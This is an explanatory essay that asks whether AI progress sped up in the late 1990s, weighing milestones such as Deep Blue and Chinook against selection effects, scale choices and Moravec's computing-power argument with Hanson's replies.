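# Did AI progress speed up in the late 1990s? Milestones, measurements and selection effects

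## What would it mean for AI progress to have sped up?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that tries to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as playing chess, translating a text or recognising spoken words. Many histories of AI describe about four decades of slow progress after 1956, then faster progress from the late 1990s, usually marked by the IBM computer Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Sceptics reply that the apparent speed-up comes from the choice of events, because lists of milestones tend to include recent and famous successes and omit older or duller ones. Some of the disagreement arises because the two sides do not always mean the same thing by "progress".

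### The field up to 1993

AI took its name from a workshop at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for ten men to work on the subject for two months. They started from the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They hoped to make a "significant advance" that summer on at least one of a list of problems that included language, abstraction and self-improvement. They conceded that computers were slow, but thought the larger obstacle was that nobody yet knew how to write programs that made full use of them.

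Bold predictions followed. Herbert Simon, another of the field's founders, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, which was thirty years too early. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development of science by 1978, and by 1970 he had pushed his estimate for an "ultraintelligent machine" back to about 1994, give or take a decade. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (2016), written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser traced such predictions to their sources and concluded that the optimism of 1956 to 1973 was real but that later writers often exaggerate it. A much-quoted 1970 magazine article reported that Marvin Minsky promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky vehemently denied saying so. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American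 computer scientists, 42% expected machines with adult human intelligence to take more than fifty years.

Histories of AI commonly describe two slumps in funding, or "AI winters". They usually trace the first to official reports that found the results disappointing. American funding for machine translation largely ended after one such report in 1966, and a hostile review by the mathematician James Lighthill in 1973 led the British government to end its support for AI at all but two universities. Congress also barred the Pentagon's research agency from funding work without a direct military purpose. It is doubtful that these cuts amounted to a slump in the whole field. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’* (Communications of the ACM) that membership of the main American interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978. The cuts hurt a few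 elite laboratories most, and people from those laboratories gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs. Membership doesn't measure what AI systems could do, but the example suggests that much of the "slow decades" story depends on who told it.

The 1980s brought a boom in expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers collected from human specialists. The showpiece was XCON, which configured customers' orders at the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). It began with 480 rules, and by DEC's own account it and a sister program cut the company's costs by over $40 million a year. Startups multiplied, and the governments of Japan, the United States and Britain invested. Then the market failed. As Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, companies that had bought software to automate expertise had to hire new experts to maintain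 it. By 1989, DEC itself had 59 technical staff doing this work. The Pentagon had abandoned its flagship project, a self-driving land vehicle, at the end of 1987, and the second AI winter, whose existence nobody seems to dispute, had set in.

In 1993 the field was poorer than before but more varied. Attendance at AI conferences had peaked in 1986 and was still falling; it reached its low around 1999, according to Haigh's *Between the Booms* in Communications of the ACM. Universities still taught AI, but grants were harder to win. In language processing, methods that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text had displaced hand-written rules by about 1992. A smaller group of researchers worked on neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting the numerical weights on links between simple units. Those at Bell Labs were training such networks to read handwritten digits.

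### A strong claim and a weak claim

The strong form of the claim is that AI abilities began to improve faster in the late 1990s and that the faster rate lasted. The weak form is only that notable successes became more frequent.

The two claims need different evidence. A list of dated events can support the weak claim if its compiler searched the earlier and later years equally hard. The strong claim needs measurements of ability from both sides of the supposed turning point, which a list of victories does not contain. Neither claim implies the other. Successes can cluster while abilities improve at a constant rate, if several abilities happen to reach human level at about the same time. Abilities may also improve faster in areas where nobody has set up a contest, leaving no victories to list.

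### Four things that can progress

Both claims are about "progress", which can mean the resources people put into AI, the scores of AI systems on a fixed task, the number of milestones, or the amount of practical use. These need not rise or fall together, and in the 1990s some of them clearly did not.

Different measures of resources moved in opposite directions. If conference attendance is any guide to the size of the research effort, that effort was near its lowest point just when abilities are supposed to have taken off. But processing power and storage were rapidly getting cheaper, so the field had fewer people (or at least fewer at conferences) but far more computing for the money.

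A fixed task gives a cleaner measure, because the test stays the same while the systems change. *When Will AI Be Created?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, includes an example from the optimisation expert Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000 to this 43-million-fold improvement and better algorithms a factor of roughly 43,000, so anyone who tracked hardware alone would have missed most of it. But two dates give only an average rate, so these figures cannot be used to determine whether the improvement came evenly over the fifteen years or mostly after 1997.

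Milestones and practical use are less direct measures of ability, as speech recognition shows. By 1984 IBM had a system that could reliably transcribe speech with a vocabulary of five thousand words, but a mainframe had to work overnight on each sentence. By the end of the 1990s, ordinary customers could buy a program that took dictation on a home computer. Dating the achievement by practical use puts it in the late 1990s, more than a decade later than dating it by accuracy alone. A list of AI milestones might leave it out altogether, since IBM did not regard the work as AI.

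The expert-systems boom was somewhat similar. Minsky and the AI researcher Roger Schank argued in 1984 that the systems then selling well relied largely on twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had made practical. If they were right, the use of AI surged even though it had gained fairly little new ability.

Scores on fixed tasks are therefore the relevant evidence for the strong claim. Resources could explain a speed-up, and milestones and practical use could be signs of one, but none of these is itself a speed-up.

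### A change of pace and a one-off jump

A speed-up in the strong sense is a change of pace, meaning a lasting increase in the rate at which a measured ability improves. A sudden improvement, even on a fixed task, isn't enough to show one, because it may be a one-off jump, after which improvement continues at the old rate.

Suppose that two chess programs each gain 50 points a year in rating, the usual measure of playing strength. In 1997 the first moves to a special-purpose machine, gains 150 points immediately, and then goes back to gaining 50 a year. The second starts gaining 80 points a year in 1997 instead. In 2002 the two are level, each 400 points above its rating before the 1997 change. By 2007 the second program is 150 points ahead, and its lead keeps growing.

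The two histories are easy to tell apart with a test every year, but they look identical if the only tests are in 1997 and 2002. A single spectacular result is even less useful, because it cannot show what happened to the rate of progress afterwards.

### Steady progress on more than one scale

There is a further difficulty, which is that the same history can speed up on one scale and not on another. Chess ratings show this well because the conversion between scales is exact. The Elo system, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo, turns the gap between two players' ratings into a prediction of the result. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, gives the formula for the expected score of player A, with rating R_A, against player B, with rating R_B:

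E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as one half and a loss as 0, so the expected score is the average number of points per game. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A player rated 400 points above the opponent has an expected score of 10/11, or about 0.91, which is ten times the opponent's.

Now let a program start 400 points behind an opponent whose strength never changes, and let it gain exactly 50 points every year.

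| Year | Rating gap | Expected score | Gain in score over four years | Odds (score ÷ opponent's score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −400 | 0.09 | – | 0.10 |
| 4 | −200 | 0.24 | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| 12 | +200 | 0.76 | 0.26 | 3.16 |
| 16 | +400 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 10.00 |

The program's rating rises in a straight line. Its expected score rises faster at first and then slows, with a gain of about 0.07 a year around year 8, three times the rate at the start. Its odds grow by a third every year, so they accelerate throughout. The columns all show the same development, but a journalist who watched only the scores might report a breakthrough between years 4 and 12, followed by a disappointing plateau.

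Elo points are no truer a measure than the other columns, because they too are a convention, and chess officials have changed it. Milvang had found that real results did not follow the official table, and in March 2024 the world chess federation compressed its ratings to make the two match again. For players between 1000 and 2000, the new rating was 0.6 times the old one plus 800. A gap of 200 points in that range became 120, and a gain of 50 points a year became 30. This change shrinks all gains within the range by the same proportion, so it could not by itself turn steady progress into a speed-up, but a conversion that stretches some parts of the scale more than others can, as the table shows.

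Some statements about pace do not depend on the choice of scale. A one-off jump in ratings is also a jump in expected score. If a program's yearly gain changes abruptly from 50 points to 80, its expected score rises 1.6 times as fast just after the change as just before, and so would its position on any other smooth scale. A sharp bend at a particular date is therefore much better evidence for a change of pace than a gentle upward curve over decades, which a different choice of units can straighten. In practice, test results are noisy and often years apart, so it may be hard to tell whether the data show a bend or a curve.

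### Why forecasters care

AI forecasters often extrapolate from past progress, and their forecasts depend on how much of the past they use. For example, the program that gained 50 points a year until 1997 and 80 a year afterwards averaged 56 points a year from 1957 to 2007. A forecaster who uses that whole record will expect the next 1,000 points to take about 18 years, while one who uses only the years since 1997 will expect 12.5. But if the program instead made a one-off jump of 150 points in 1997 and otherwise kept gaining 50 a year, the recent record is misleading. It averages 65 points a year, which suggests that the next 1,000 points will take about 15 years, but at 50 points a year they will take 20.

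A similar choice arises for forecasters who do not measure ability at all. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Tom Davidson estimates the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a human, by treating each year of unsuccessful effort as a failed trial. Epoch AI, a research group, explains in a guide to the method that counting from 1956 gives 65 failures by 2021. If the chance in the first year was 1 in 100, Davidson's preferred rule puts the chance for the next year after n failures at 1 in (100 + n), so more failures lower the estimate. The chance of AGI by 2036 comes out at 9% when he counts from 1956 and 12% when he counts from 2000. When he counts growth in the total number of researcher-years instead of calendar years, the two figures are 15% and 25%.

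Davidson's later date marks when serious effort began, which is not quite the same as a change of pace. The starting date also affects this method's results less than the initial guess about difficulty does. Lowering the first-year chance to 1 in 1,000 reduces the 9% to 1%. Forecasters' conclusions may also not depend much on such arguments. In *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, Muehlhauser (2015) recalls discussing with other forecasters how to extrapolate from the field's history, given that it had received very little investment for most of that time. Even when he seemed to change someone's mind on such a point, their overall estimate rarely moved.

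## Which milestones are used to support the claim?

The claim seems to have no standard statement. Lists of AI's successes often include a sentence or two about the pace of progress, and readers often take the claim from them. Its versions differ a good deal, including on when the speed-up started.

### Who has made the claim

Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the clearest early version of the claim in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He wrote that research on intelligent machines had "marked time" for thirty of its first fifty years, but that seeds people had called barren were now "suddenly sprouting". His examples included machines that read text and recognised speech, robots that drove across the country and crawled across Mars, and a program that had proved a theorem. This is close to the strong claim, because Moravec held that abilities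 themselves were improving faster and would continue to. But he put the turning point at 1990, when he thought AI researchers began to get faster computers, rather than at Deep Blue's victory seven years later. He submitted the paper in December 1997, so he had less than eight years of the new period to judge from.

Later versions of the claim are vaguer. *A brief history of AI* (2021) connects the late 1990s with better microchips and the growth of the internet, and then with renewed interest from industry. Interest is a resource, though, and is weak evidence of what the systems could do. *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) names Deep Blue and the driving contests of the 2000s as milestones in a "modern resurgence" that began with new methods in the late 1980s and 1990s. *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of the field's first seventy years, describes rapid advances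 "especially in the last two decades", which would mean from about 2003. The World Economic Forum (2024), in a short popular history, dates the acceleration to 2020–2024.

Several of these authors placed the speed-up in their own recent past. There may have been more than one speed-up, and a handful of texts is not a proper sample, but this pattern is a reason to be wary of any author's impression that progress has recently sped up.

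Others see steady progress in much the same events. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), whose author also compiled a list of milestones, called progress "so steady" that some futurologists simply extend the trend. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* gives Deep Blue as an example of machines "steadily surpassing" people in one domain after another since the dawn of computing. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial about Deep Blue and its successors, the computer scientist Moshe Vardi wrote of "inexorable progress over the past 50 years".

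Two works that a reader might expect to make the claim do not really make it. In the MIRI essay on forecasting AI, Muehlhauser thought that software improves in fits and starts, with computer chess as a possible exception. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, was describing the mood of the field when he wrote that the second AI winter "gradually thawed" by the 1990s, as neural networks and other new techniques revived optimism. His much-used table of game-playing programs gives the best result in each of about a dozen games. He concluded from it that AI already outperformed people in many domains, which could be true whether or not progress had sped up.

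None of three 2017 assessments of AI progress dates a speed-up to the late 1990s. Two were conflicting responses, within days, to the first AI Index, a collection of statistics about the field that a Stanford-based group published that year. Stanford News (2017) reported that human-level AI had in some ways already arrived, in chess, Go and the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, although computers still lagged considerably in generalising. In BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017), a columnist saw only a quantitative leap based on more power and more data. Earlier that year, the American research organisation CNA had cited a batch of recent successes, along with IBM's 2011 quiz victory, as evidence that humanity had "already crossed over into an era" of AI outperforming people.

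### Deep Blue

Each event on the usual lists may have shown a new ability, a known method running on more computing power, a long effort reaching its goal, or some combination of these. Deep Blue, for example, was a long effort that succeeded largely by running a known method much faster.

The effort began in the 1970s, when Ken Thompson at Bell Labs built a chess computer called Belle. As Moravec describes it, Thompson laid out its circuits like a chessboard and ran wires between them along the paths of the pieces, so that Belle could find every legal move in a position almost at once. In the 1980s, students at Carnegie Mellon fitted a similar move-finder onto a single chip. Their machine, Deep Thought, examined about 700,000 positions a second, and in 1988 it became the first computer to beat a grandmaster in a tournament. Part of the team then moved to IBM to build a computer that could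 beat the world champion.

The method was decades old. A chess program tries each legal move, then each possible reply, then each answer to that reply, and so on to some depth. It scores every position it reaches, based on the pieces left, the safety of the kings and similar features. It then chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force against the opponent's best replies. Looking further ahead generally improves play, but each extra half-move (a move by one side) multiplies the number of positions, so a program must be much faster to look even slightly further ahead.

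Deep Blue got that speed from special hardware. In the 1997 machine, about thirty general-purpose processors searched the first few moves and passed the resulting positions to 480 chips that could only play chess. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu 1999), written by the chips' designer, puts the speed of each at 2 to 2.5 million positions a second. Together they could have searched about a billion positions a second at full speed, but in practice the machine sustained about 200 million, enough to look ahead fourteen half-moves on average. Deep Blue also had a large store of openings and endgames, and grandmasters had helped its builders tune how it scored positions.

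Moravec calculated how fast a general-purpose computer would have needed to be to match Deep Blue's chess search. A chess program on such a machine took about 16,000 instructions to examine one position, so examining 200 million positions a second would have required 3.2 trillion instructions a second, or roughly 3 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Deep Blue offered only about a thousand MIPS for any purpose other than chess.

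The first match against Kasparov took place in Philadelphia in February 1996, with an earlier version of the machine that examined about 100 million positions a second. Deep Blue won the opening game, which no computer had done before against a reigning champion. Kasparov then found its weaknesses, won three games and drew the other two, for a final score of 4–2. Before the rematch, IBM roughly doubled the machine's speed and let the team adjust its scoring of positions between games.

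Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3½ to 2½ in New York in May 1997. Kasparov won the first game and lost the second, and the next three were draws. In the sixth he blundered early and resigned within an hour, according to Bunk's *What the History of AI Tells Us About its Future*. IBM's own account, *Deep Blue*, calls the victory an "inflection point in computing".

Kasparov and Deep Blue were level before the last game of their 1997 match. If Kasparov had won that game, he would have won the match, and the most famous milestone would have a later date even though the machine would have been just as strong. The delay might have been short. Hsu estimated that a redesigned chip made with a more modern process could examine about 30 million positions a second, and thought it might let a desktop computer beat the world champion.

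The victory also followed decades of progress, which AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes as "fairly regular" since 1951. The MIRI essay reports that the chess writer David Levy asked participants at the 1989 world computer chess championship when a program would beat the human champion. Thirteen named a year from 1992 to 1995, earlier than Deep Blue's win, one named 1997, 28 named later years and one answered "never". Most of these specialists were too pessimistic, but nearly all of them expected a program to win eventually.

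The result looked like more than a chess result because people had long believed that chess required general intelligence. I. J. Good had written in 1976 that a program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace" of an ultra-intelligent machine. It did not, Bostrom explains, because a special-purpose algorithm on fast processors was enough to play at that level, and a machine built that way can do nothing else.

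John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth workshop, was dismissive for a similar reason. Vardi quotes his complaint that the "fixation" of computer chess on tournament success had "come at scientific cost". McCarthy was disappointed that Deep Blue won through sheer computing power, without anything like an expert's understanding of the game. Programs could succeed in tournaments by any method that made them strong, so builders had little reason to study how people play well while examining so few positions. His complaint counts against treating the victory as a sign of how fast the rest of AI was moving, though it doesn't show that Deep Blue was any weaker than it looked.

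### Checkers and Othello

Chinook, a program by Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta, became world checkers champion in 1994, when the reigning champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness after six draws. According to Bostrom, this was the first time a program won an official world championship in a game of skill. Chinook searched ahead much as chess programs do and consulted a large database of endgame positions whose outcomes Schaeffer's team had already calculated. The team later extended the same approach to solve the game, showing that perfect play by both sides leads to a draw. So Chinook's win, too, came from a known method with more computing and storage. Moravec remarked that checkers "isn't very glamorous" and that few people noticed the win.

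Three months after Deep Blue's win, the program Logistello beat the world Othello champion, Takeshi Murakami, 6–0. Like the chess machines, it relied on search, but it had learned how to score positions from a large number of games instead of from experts. Its win was far more decisive than Deep Blue's, which suggests that Othello programs had overtaken the best humans some time before the match. According to the BloombergQuint column, a computer had already beaten humans at Othello in 1980. The Othello milestone could therefore be dated to 1980 or 1997, depending on whether it requires beating some strong players or winning a full match against the champion.

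### Driving

In 1995 Navlab 5, a minivan from Carnegie Mellon, crossed the United States with a computer doing nearly all the steering while the two researchers on board worked the accelerator and brakes. The same year, a robot car by the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns drove about 1,000 miles in ordinary traffic, from Munich to Denmark and back, and overtook other cars without help. A safety driver rarely had to take over. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who described this trip in the retrospective *2006* (2007), also credits Dickmanns's team with the first reliable robot cars, in the early 1980s. The 1995 drives were impressive, but they demonstrated an ability that engineers had been improving for more than a decade.

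In 2004 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered a prize for a vehicle that could drive itself across about 140 miles of desert with nobody on board. No entrant got further than about seven miles. In October 2005 five vehicles completed a similar course of about 130 miles. The winner, from Stanford University, combined laser range-finders with learning methods that picked out drivable ground. In 2007 DARPA moved the contest to a mock town, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules and deal with other cars.

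Of all the events on these lists, the contests are perhaps the best evidence of a new ability, because no driver could rescue the machine. They also come closest to repeating a test. But the increase from seven miles to 130 overstates how much the vehicles improved in nineteen months, because a vehicle that gets stuck at the first serious obstacle scores seven miles even if it could have managed most of the others.

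The date given for self-driving varies even more than the date given for Othello. Muehlhauser's essay *Superstition in Retreat* describes a cartoon from a 1999 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in which a man pins up a list of things that only humans can do while the entries keep falling off the wall. Muehlhauser comments that machines could not drive cars when the cartoon appeared, but could by the time he wrote the essay. Moravec, writing before the cartoon appeared, counted robots that "drive cross-country" among the successes of the 1990s. Both statements are reasonable, given different ideas of what counts as driving.

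### A proof, dictation and a quiz

The theorem in Moravec's list was the Robbins conjecture. The mathematician Herbert Robbins had conjectured that a certain short set of equations is enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Mathematicians failed to prove this for sixty years, until a program called EQP, at Argonne National Laboratory, found a proof in 1996. By Moravec's account, it ran for five weeks on a computer of 50 MIPS, an ordinary speed at the time.

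Machines had been proving theorems since the 1950s, when a program called the Logic Theorist proved most of the theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, a standard work on logic, and found one proof more elegant than the original. The 1996 proof was new because people did not already have the answer. More computing power helped, but it cannot be the whole explanation. In Bostrom's example of a system with five axioms and one rule of inference, a program can check all 3,125 possible five-line proofs, but there are about 8.9 × 10^34 possible fifty-line proofs, too many for any computer to check. A prover needs good methods for choosing which steps to try, and EQP's methods were good enough for this problem. EQP is therefore a better example of progress in AI methods than Deep Blue, though it is much less famous.

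Consumer dictation software, by contrast, shows an ability that had existed in laboratories for years. It uses statistical methods to learn from recordings how likely each sound is to follow another within a word, then searches for the words that best explain new speech. In 1992 a group at Carnegie Mellon under Raj Reddy demonstrated Sphinx II, which could follow continuous speech from any English speaker with a vocabulary of several thousand words. The group had trained it on hundreds of hours of speech from thousands of volunteers. It needed a 15-MIPS workstation and another 100 MIPS of special signal-processing circuitry. Personal computers were powerful enough within a few years, so the late-1990s milestone is the arrival of cheap hardware for methods that already worked.

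Watson, an IBM system, beat the two most successful *Jeopardy!* players, Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, in February 2011. The quiz's clues cover almost any subject and often depend on wordplay, so the task was much less clearly defined than a board game. IBM's engineers built Watson mostly by combining many existing techniques for searching text and weighing candidate answers, but no earlier system had answered such questions at a champion's level. Searle's objection that Watson did not know it had won may be true, but it has no bearing on how well Watson answered. The date is a more relevant problem. Watson came fourteen years after Deep Blue, so a sudden improvement around 2010 would explain its win just as well as a lasting one that began in 1997.

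### Successes before 1990

Popular lists often omit comparable successes from earlier decades. Arthur Samuel wrote a checkers program at IBM in 1952, and by 1955 he had a version that learned from experience. Bostrom, whose table does include the older games, calls it the first program to play a game better than its creator. It later beat Robert Nealey, whom Moravec describes as a Connecticut champion. In 1979 Hans Berliner's backgammon program, BKG, defeated the world champion, eighteen years before Deep Blue did the same in chess. In 1981 Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko won the American championship in Traveller TCS, a game of futuristic naval war. It won again in 1982, and the organisers changed the rules to stop its unorthodox strategies.

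These were real successes, but some are weaker than they sound. Nealey was far below world-champion level. BKG won an exhibition match, and Berliner himself attributed the win to lucky dice. A better date for backgammon is arguably 1992, when Gerry Tesauro's TD-Gammon reached championship level after learning largely by playing against itself. Its method was newer than Deep Blue's and closer to those behind later successes, but TD-Gammon had no televised match to make it famous.

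For most of the tasks on the usual lists there is an earlier result as well as a later one:

| Task | Earlier result | Later milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | Samuel's program outplays its author (1955) | Chinook becomes world champion (1994) |
| Proving theorems | Logic Theorist proves known theorems (1950s) | EQP proves an open conjecture (1996) |
| Backgammon | BKG beats the world champion, with luck (1979) | TD-Gammon reaches championship level (1992) |
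| Othello | A program beats human players (1980) | Logistello beats the world champion 6–0 (1997) |
| Dictation | IBM's system transcribes speech on a mainframe (1984) | Home computers take dictation (late 1990s) |
| Chess | Deep Thought beats a grandmaster (1988) | Deep Blue beats the world champion (1997) |

A defender of the claim can fairly reply that the later results are better. Beating a world champion is harder than beating a grandmaster, and proving an open conjecture is a greater achievement than proving a known theorem. Several such results do cluster in the 1990s. But in every row, people had been working on the task for years, and two dates give only the average rate of progress between them.

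Such a table leaves out some successes because nobody held a contest for them. DEC's expert system XCON is one example. Another is the programs that could read most printed and typewritten text by the end of the 1980s. Moravec included reading machines among his examples, though they rarely appear beside Deep Blue in later lists.

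## What could have made AI progress faster in the 1990s?

Several changes between the late 1980s and 2000 could have sped up AI progress. Researchers got faster computers, replaced hand-written rules with statistics, and began to test rival systems on the same data. Text became plentiful, and companies began to sell the resulting systems. This section starts with computers because Moravec gave dates and numbers for them.

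### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Moravec blamed AI's three stagnant decades on its researchers' computers, which hardly got any faster. By his estimate, general computing power grew by a factor of about 100,000 from 1960 to 1990. This is consistent with his doubling times of two years until 1980 and 18 months in the 1980s, which give a factor of about 104,000. Yet a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS in 1990.

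The gains had gone into making machines cheaper. In the late 1950s the few AI centres had the largest computers available, which ran at a good fraction of a MIPS. In the 1960s they bought medium-sized machines of similar speed for a few million dollars each, and for most of the 1970s they made do with PDP-10s, at just under 1 MIPS. In the early 1980s a group could buy a 1-MIPS VAX for $100,000, and by the middle of the decade a researcher could have a personal workstation of the same speed for about $10,000.

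Moravec (1998) attributes the freeze to "dilution", meaning that funding fell while the number of computers rose, in the caption to *The big freeze*, a chart of these machines. Haigh's membership figures in Communications of the ACM are consistent with the rise in computers, since the AI community nearly tripled in the mid-1970s. Beliefs about what AI needed also contributed to the freeze. John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, held that existing computers were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical breakthroughs.

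In 1990 a low-end personal computer provided 1 MIPS for $1,000. Moravec argued that nobody needed a cheaper machine, so the falling price of computing power began to bring faster computers rather than cheaper ones. The power available to individual AI programs then "doubled yearly, to 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998".

Doubling every year from 1 MIPS in 1990 would give 16 MIPS in 1994 and 256 in 1998, about half of what he reports. His figures do fit yearly doubling between 1994 and 1998, so the discrepancy comes from the first four years, when a thirtyfold rise requires doubling about every ten months. Starting from 1 MIPS in 1989 instead would give 32 in 1994 and 512 in 1998, which roughly match his figures.

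Moravec had a 20-MIPS workstation on his desk in 1992, whereas yearly doubling from 1990 would have given him only 4 MIPS. His workstation may not have been typical, or researchers' computers may have made a one-off jump around 1990 and then improved more slowly, since going from 20 MIPS in 1992 to 500 in 1998 requires a doubling only about every 15 months. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled that the 100-MIPS machines of the mid-1990s were "expensive workstations", which suggests that laboratories were choosing to spend more than the $1,000 minimum. Researchers' computers still became much faster after 1990 under either explanation, but the figures are too rough to show exactly how this happened.

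### What the extra speed bought

Faster computers matter only if they let programs do new things. Moravec's evidence for this came mostly from computer vision, his own field, where he matched tasks to the speeds that they required:

| Speed (MIPS) | What a vision program can do | Moravec's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Track a white line or a white spot | Three decades of vision research |
| 10 | Follow a complicated grey patch | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
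| 100 | Follow a road | The long drives by Carnegie Mellon's Navlab |
| 1,000 | Sense its surroundings roughly in three dimensions | Several programs that used two cameras |
| 10,000 | Find objects in clutter | Demonstrations that took about an hour at 10 MIPS |

The last row is an extrapolation. A job that takes an hour at 10 MIPS takes 3.6 seconds at 10,000 MIPS, if the program can use all the extra speed.

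Faster computers also changed which methods worked best. Moravec wrote that at 1 MIPS the best programs were finely hand-crafted, because they had no computing power to waste. At 100 MIPS, a program could weigh its input against a wide range of hypotheses. Doing so took more adjustable numbers than a programmer could set by hand, so programs that learned the numbers from examples did better. Reading machines, for instance, still relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters in the late 1980s, when they ran at about 10 MIPS. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn an unusual typeface from samples.

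The table applies best to tasks that a machine must do in real time. A robot can't drive if it needs an hour to see the next bend, whereas a mathematician can wait for a proof. EQP's proof of the Robbins conjecture took five weeks at 50 MIPS, and would have taken nearly five years at 1 MIPS. That would still have been possible, although researchers learn much less when every experiment takes years. So if Moravec is right, the speed-up after 1990 should be largest in robotics, vision and live speech, and smallest in chess, oil exploration and intelligence gathering, which he listed as the fields that had large computers all along.

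### Whose computer matters?

The journal that published Moravec's paper also published an exchange about it. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the largest one any AI researcher could use.

Moravec's argument has a problem whether AI progress depends on the typical computer researchers used or the largest. If it depends on the typical computer, a funder could speed up AI by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the largest, 1 MIPS is the wrong figure, and Moravec needed to show how powerful the largest computers were between 1960 and 1990. Hanson thought some AI researchers had used Connection Machines, computers with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

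Moravec replied that AI had never had the money for supercomputers. Only a handful existed, and most of them were used to design nuclear weapons or break codes. Robotics researchers had repeatedly tried to build cheap special-purpose machines for vision, but these took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less.

The Connection Machine was a large example of this. Several AI laboratories received a model with 4,096 processors linked in a grid. In 1992 Moravec spent a sabbatical at the manufacturer, Thinking Machines, and tried half a dozen ways to run his robot-mapping program on one. The program had to keep lining up two grids of data, and communication between the processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS of useful work. Two of the workstations on his desk could have done as much, more cheaply and with less trouble.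 He wrote that other users had the same experience and that the machines saw very little use.

This is a good answer about one machine, but it doesn't fully answer Hanson. Moravec also mentioned running learning programs on a few dozen workstations at a time, for weeks over the holidays. IBM's speech researchers had a mainframe in 1984, and Carnegie Mellon's Sphinx II had 100 MIPS of special circuitry in 1992. Some of the best work therefore used far more computing power than a typical computer had, and its history is less likely to have a sharp bend in 1990.

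### Fewer researchers with bigger computers

Hanson suggested dismissing researchers, and Moravec estimated that giving all the equipment to 1% of AI sites would give each of them a hundred times as much computing, equal to about seven years of growth at one doubling a year. But he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the plan would still work by Moravec's logic, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each with ten times as much.

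Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would matter in extreme cases, but argued that computing set the pace "under current circumstances". A few days later he offered a simple model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS workstation with its support each cost $100,000 a year. He assumed that human-level AI requires 100 million MIPS and that the price of computing halves every year. The required increase in computing power is a millionfold, or about twenty doublings.

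| Researchers | Computing per researcher | Human-level AI possible in |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 × baseline | Year 20 |
| 500 | 2 × baseline | Year 19 |
| 125 | 8 × baseline | Year 17 |
| 10 | 100 × baseline | Year 14 |

In these figures, the remaining researchers share only the field's computing budget. Spending the dismissed researchers' salaries on computers as well would bring the later rows forward by up to another year. The gains are still small. Dismissing 99% of the field saves six years out of twenty, because waiting a year increases computing power as much as doubling the money does. When another commentator asked why nobody simply paid for a supercomputer, Moravec likewise replied that computing power grows exponentially with time but only linearly with money.

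Moravec acknowledged a large gap in the model, which assumes that the remaining researchers can still make all the necessary discoveries. He doubted that ten people could, because discoveries depend partly on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Hanson replied that the model therefore needed a production function, a formula for how many successful experiments a given number of researchers and computers would produce. He added that if a huge workforce were no less efficient than a small one, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of people on the day computers became cheap enough.

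In the 1990s, computing per researcher rose steeply while the number of researchers, by some measures, fell. If both affect progress, the net effect depends on how they combine, and Moravec had no formula for that.

### Computing or knowledge?

Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples, which were chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting. Hanson wrote that many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they thought computing speed was the obstacle there. They chose fields in which they thought the obstacle was how much a program knew. If they were right, a faster computer would not have helped them much, and Moravec's evidence came from the fields most favourable to his theory.

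Moravec thought those researchers had made "a giant mistake". He argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and would require enormous amounts of both computing and knowledge. Hanson asked whether he accepted that acquiring all that knowledge might not keep pace with hardware. Moravec stopped short of agreeing, but he expected bigger AI systems to need much more experimentation and data gathering than the field had yet managed. This concession makes data a second possible bottleneck.

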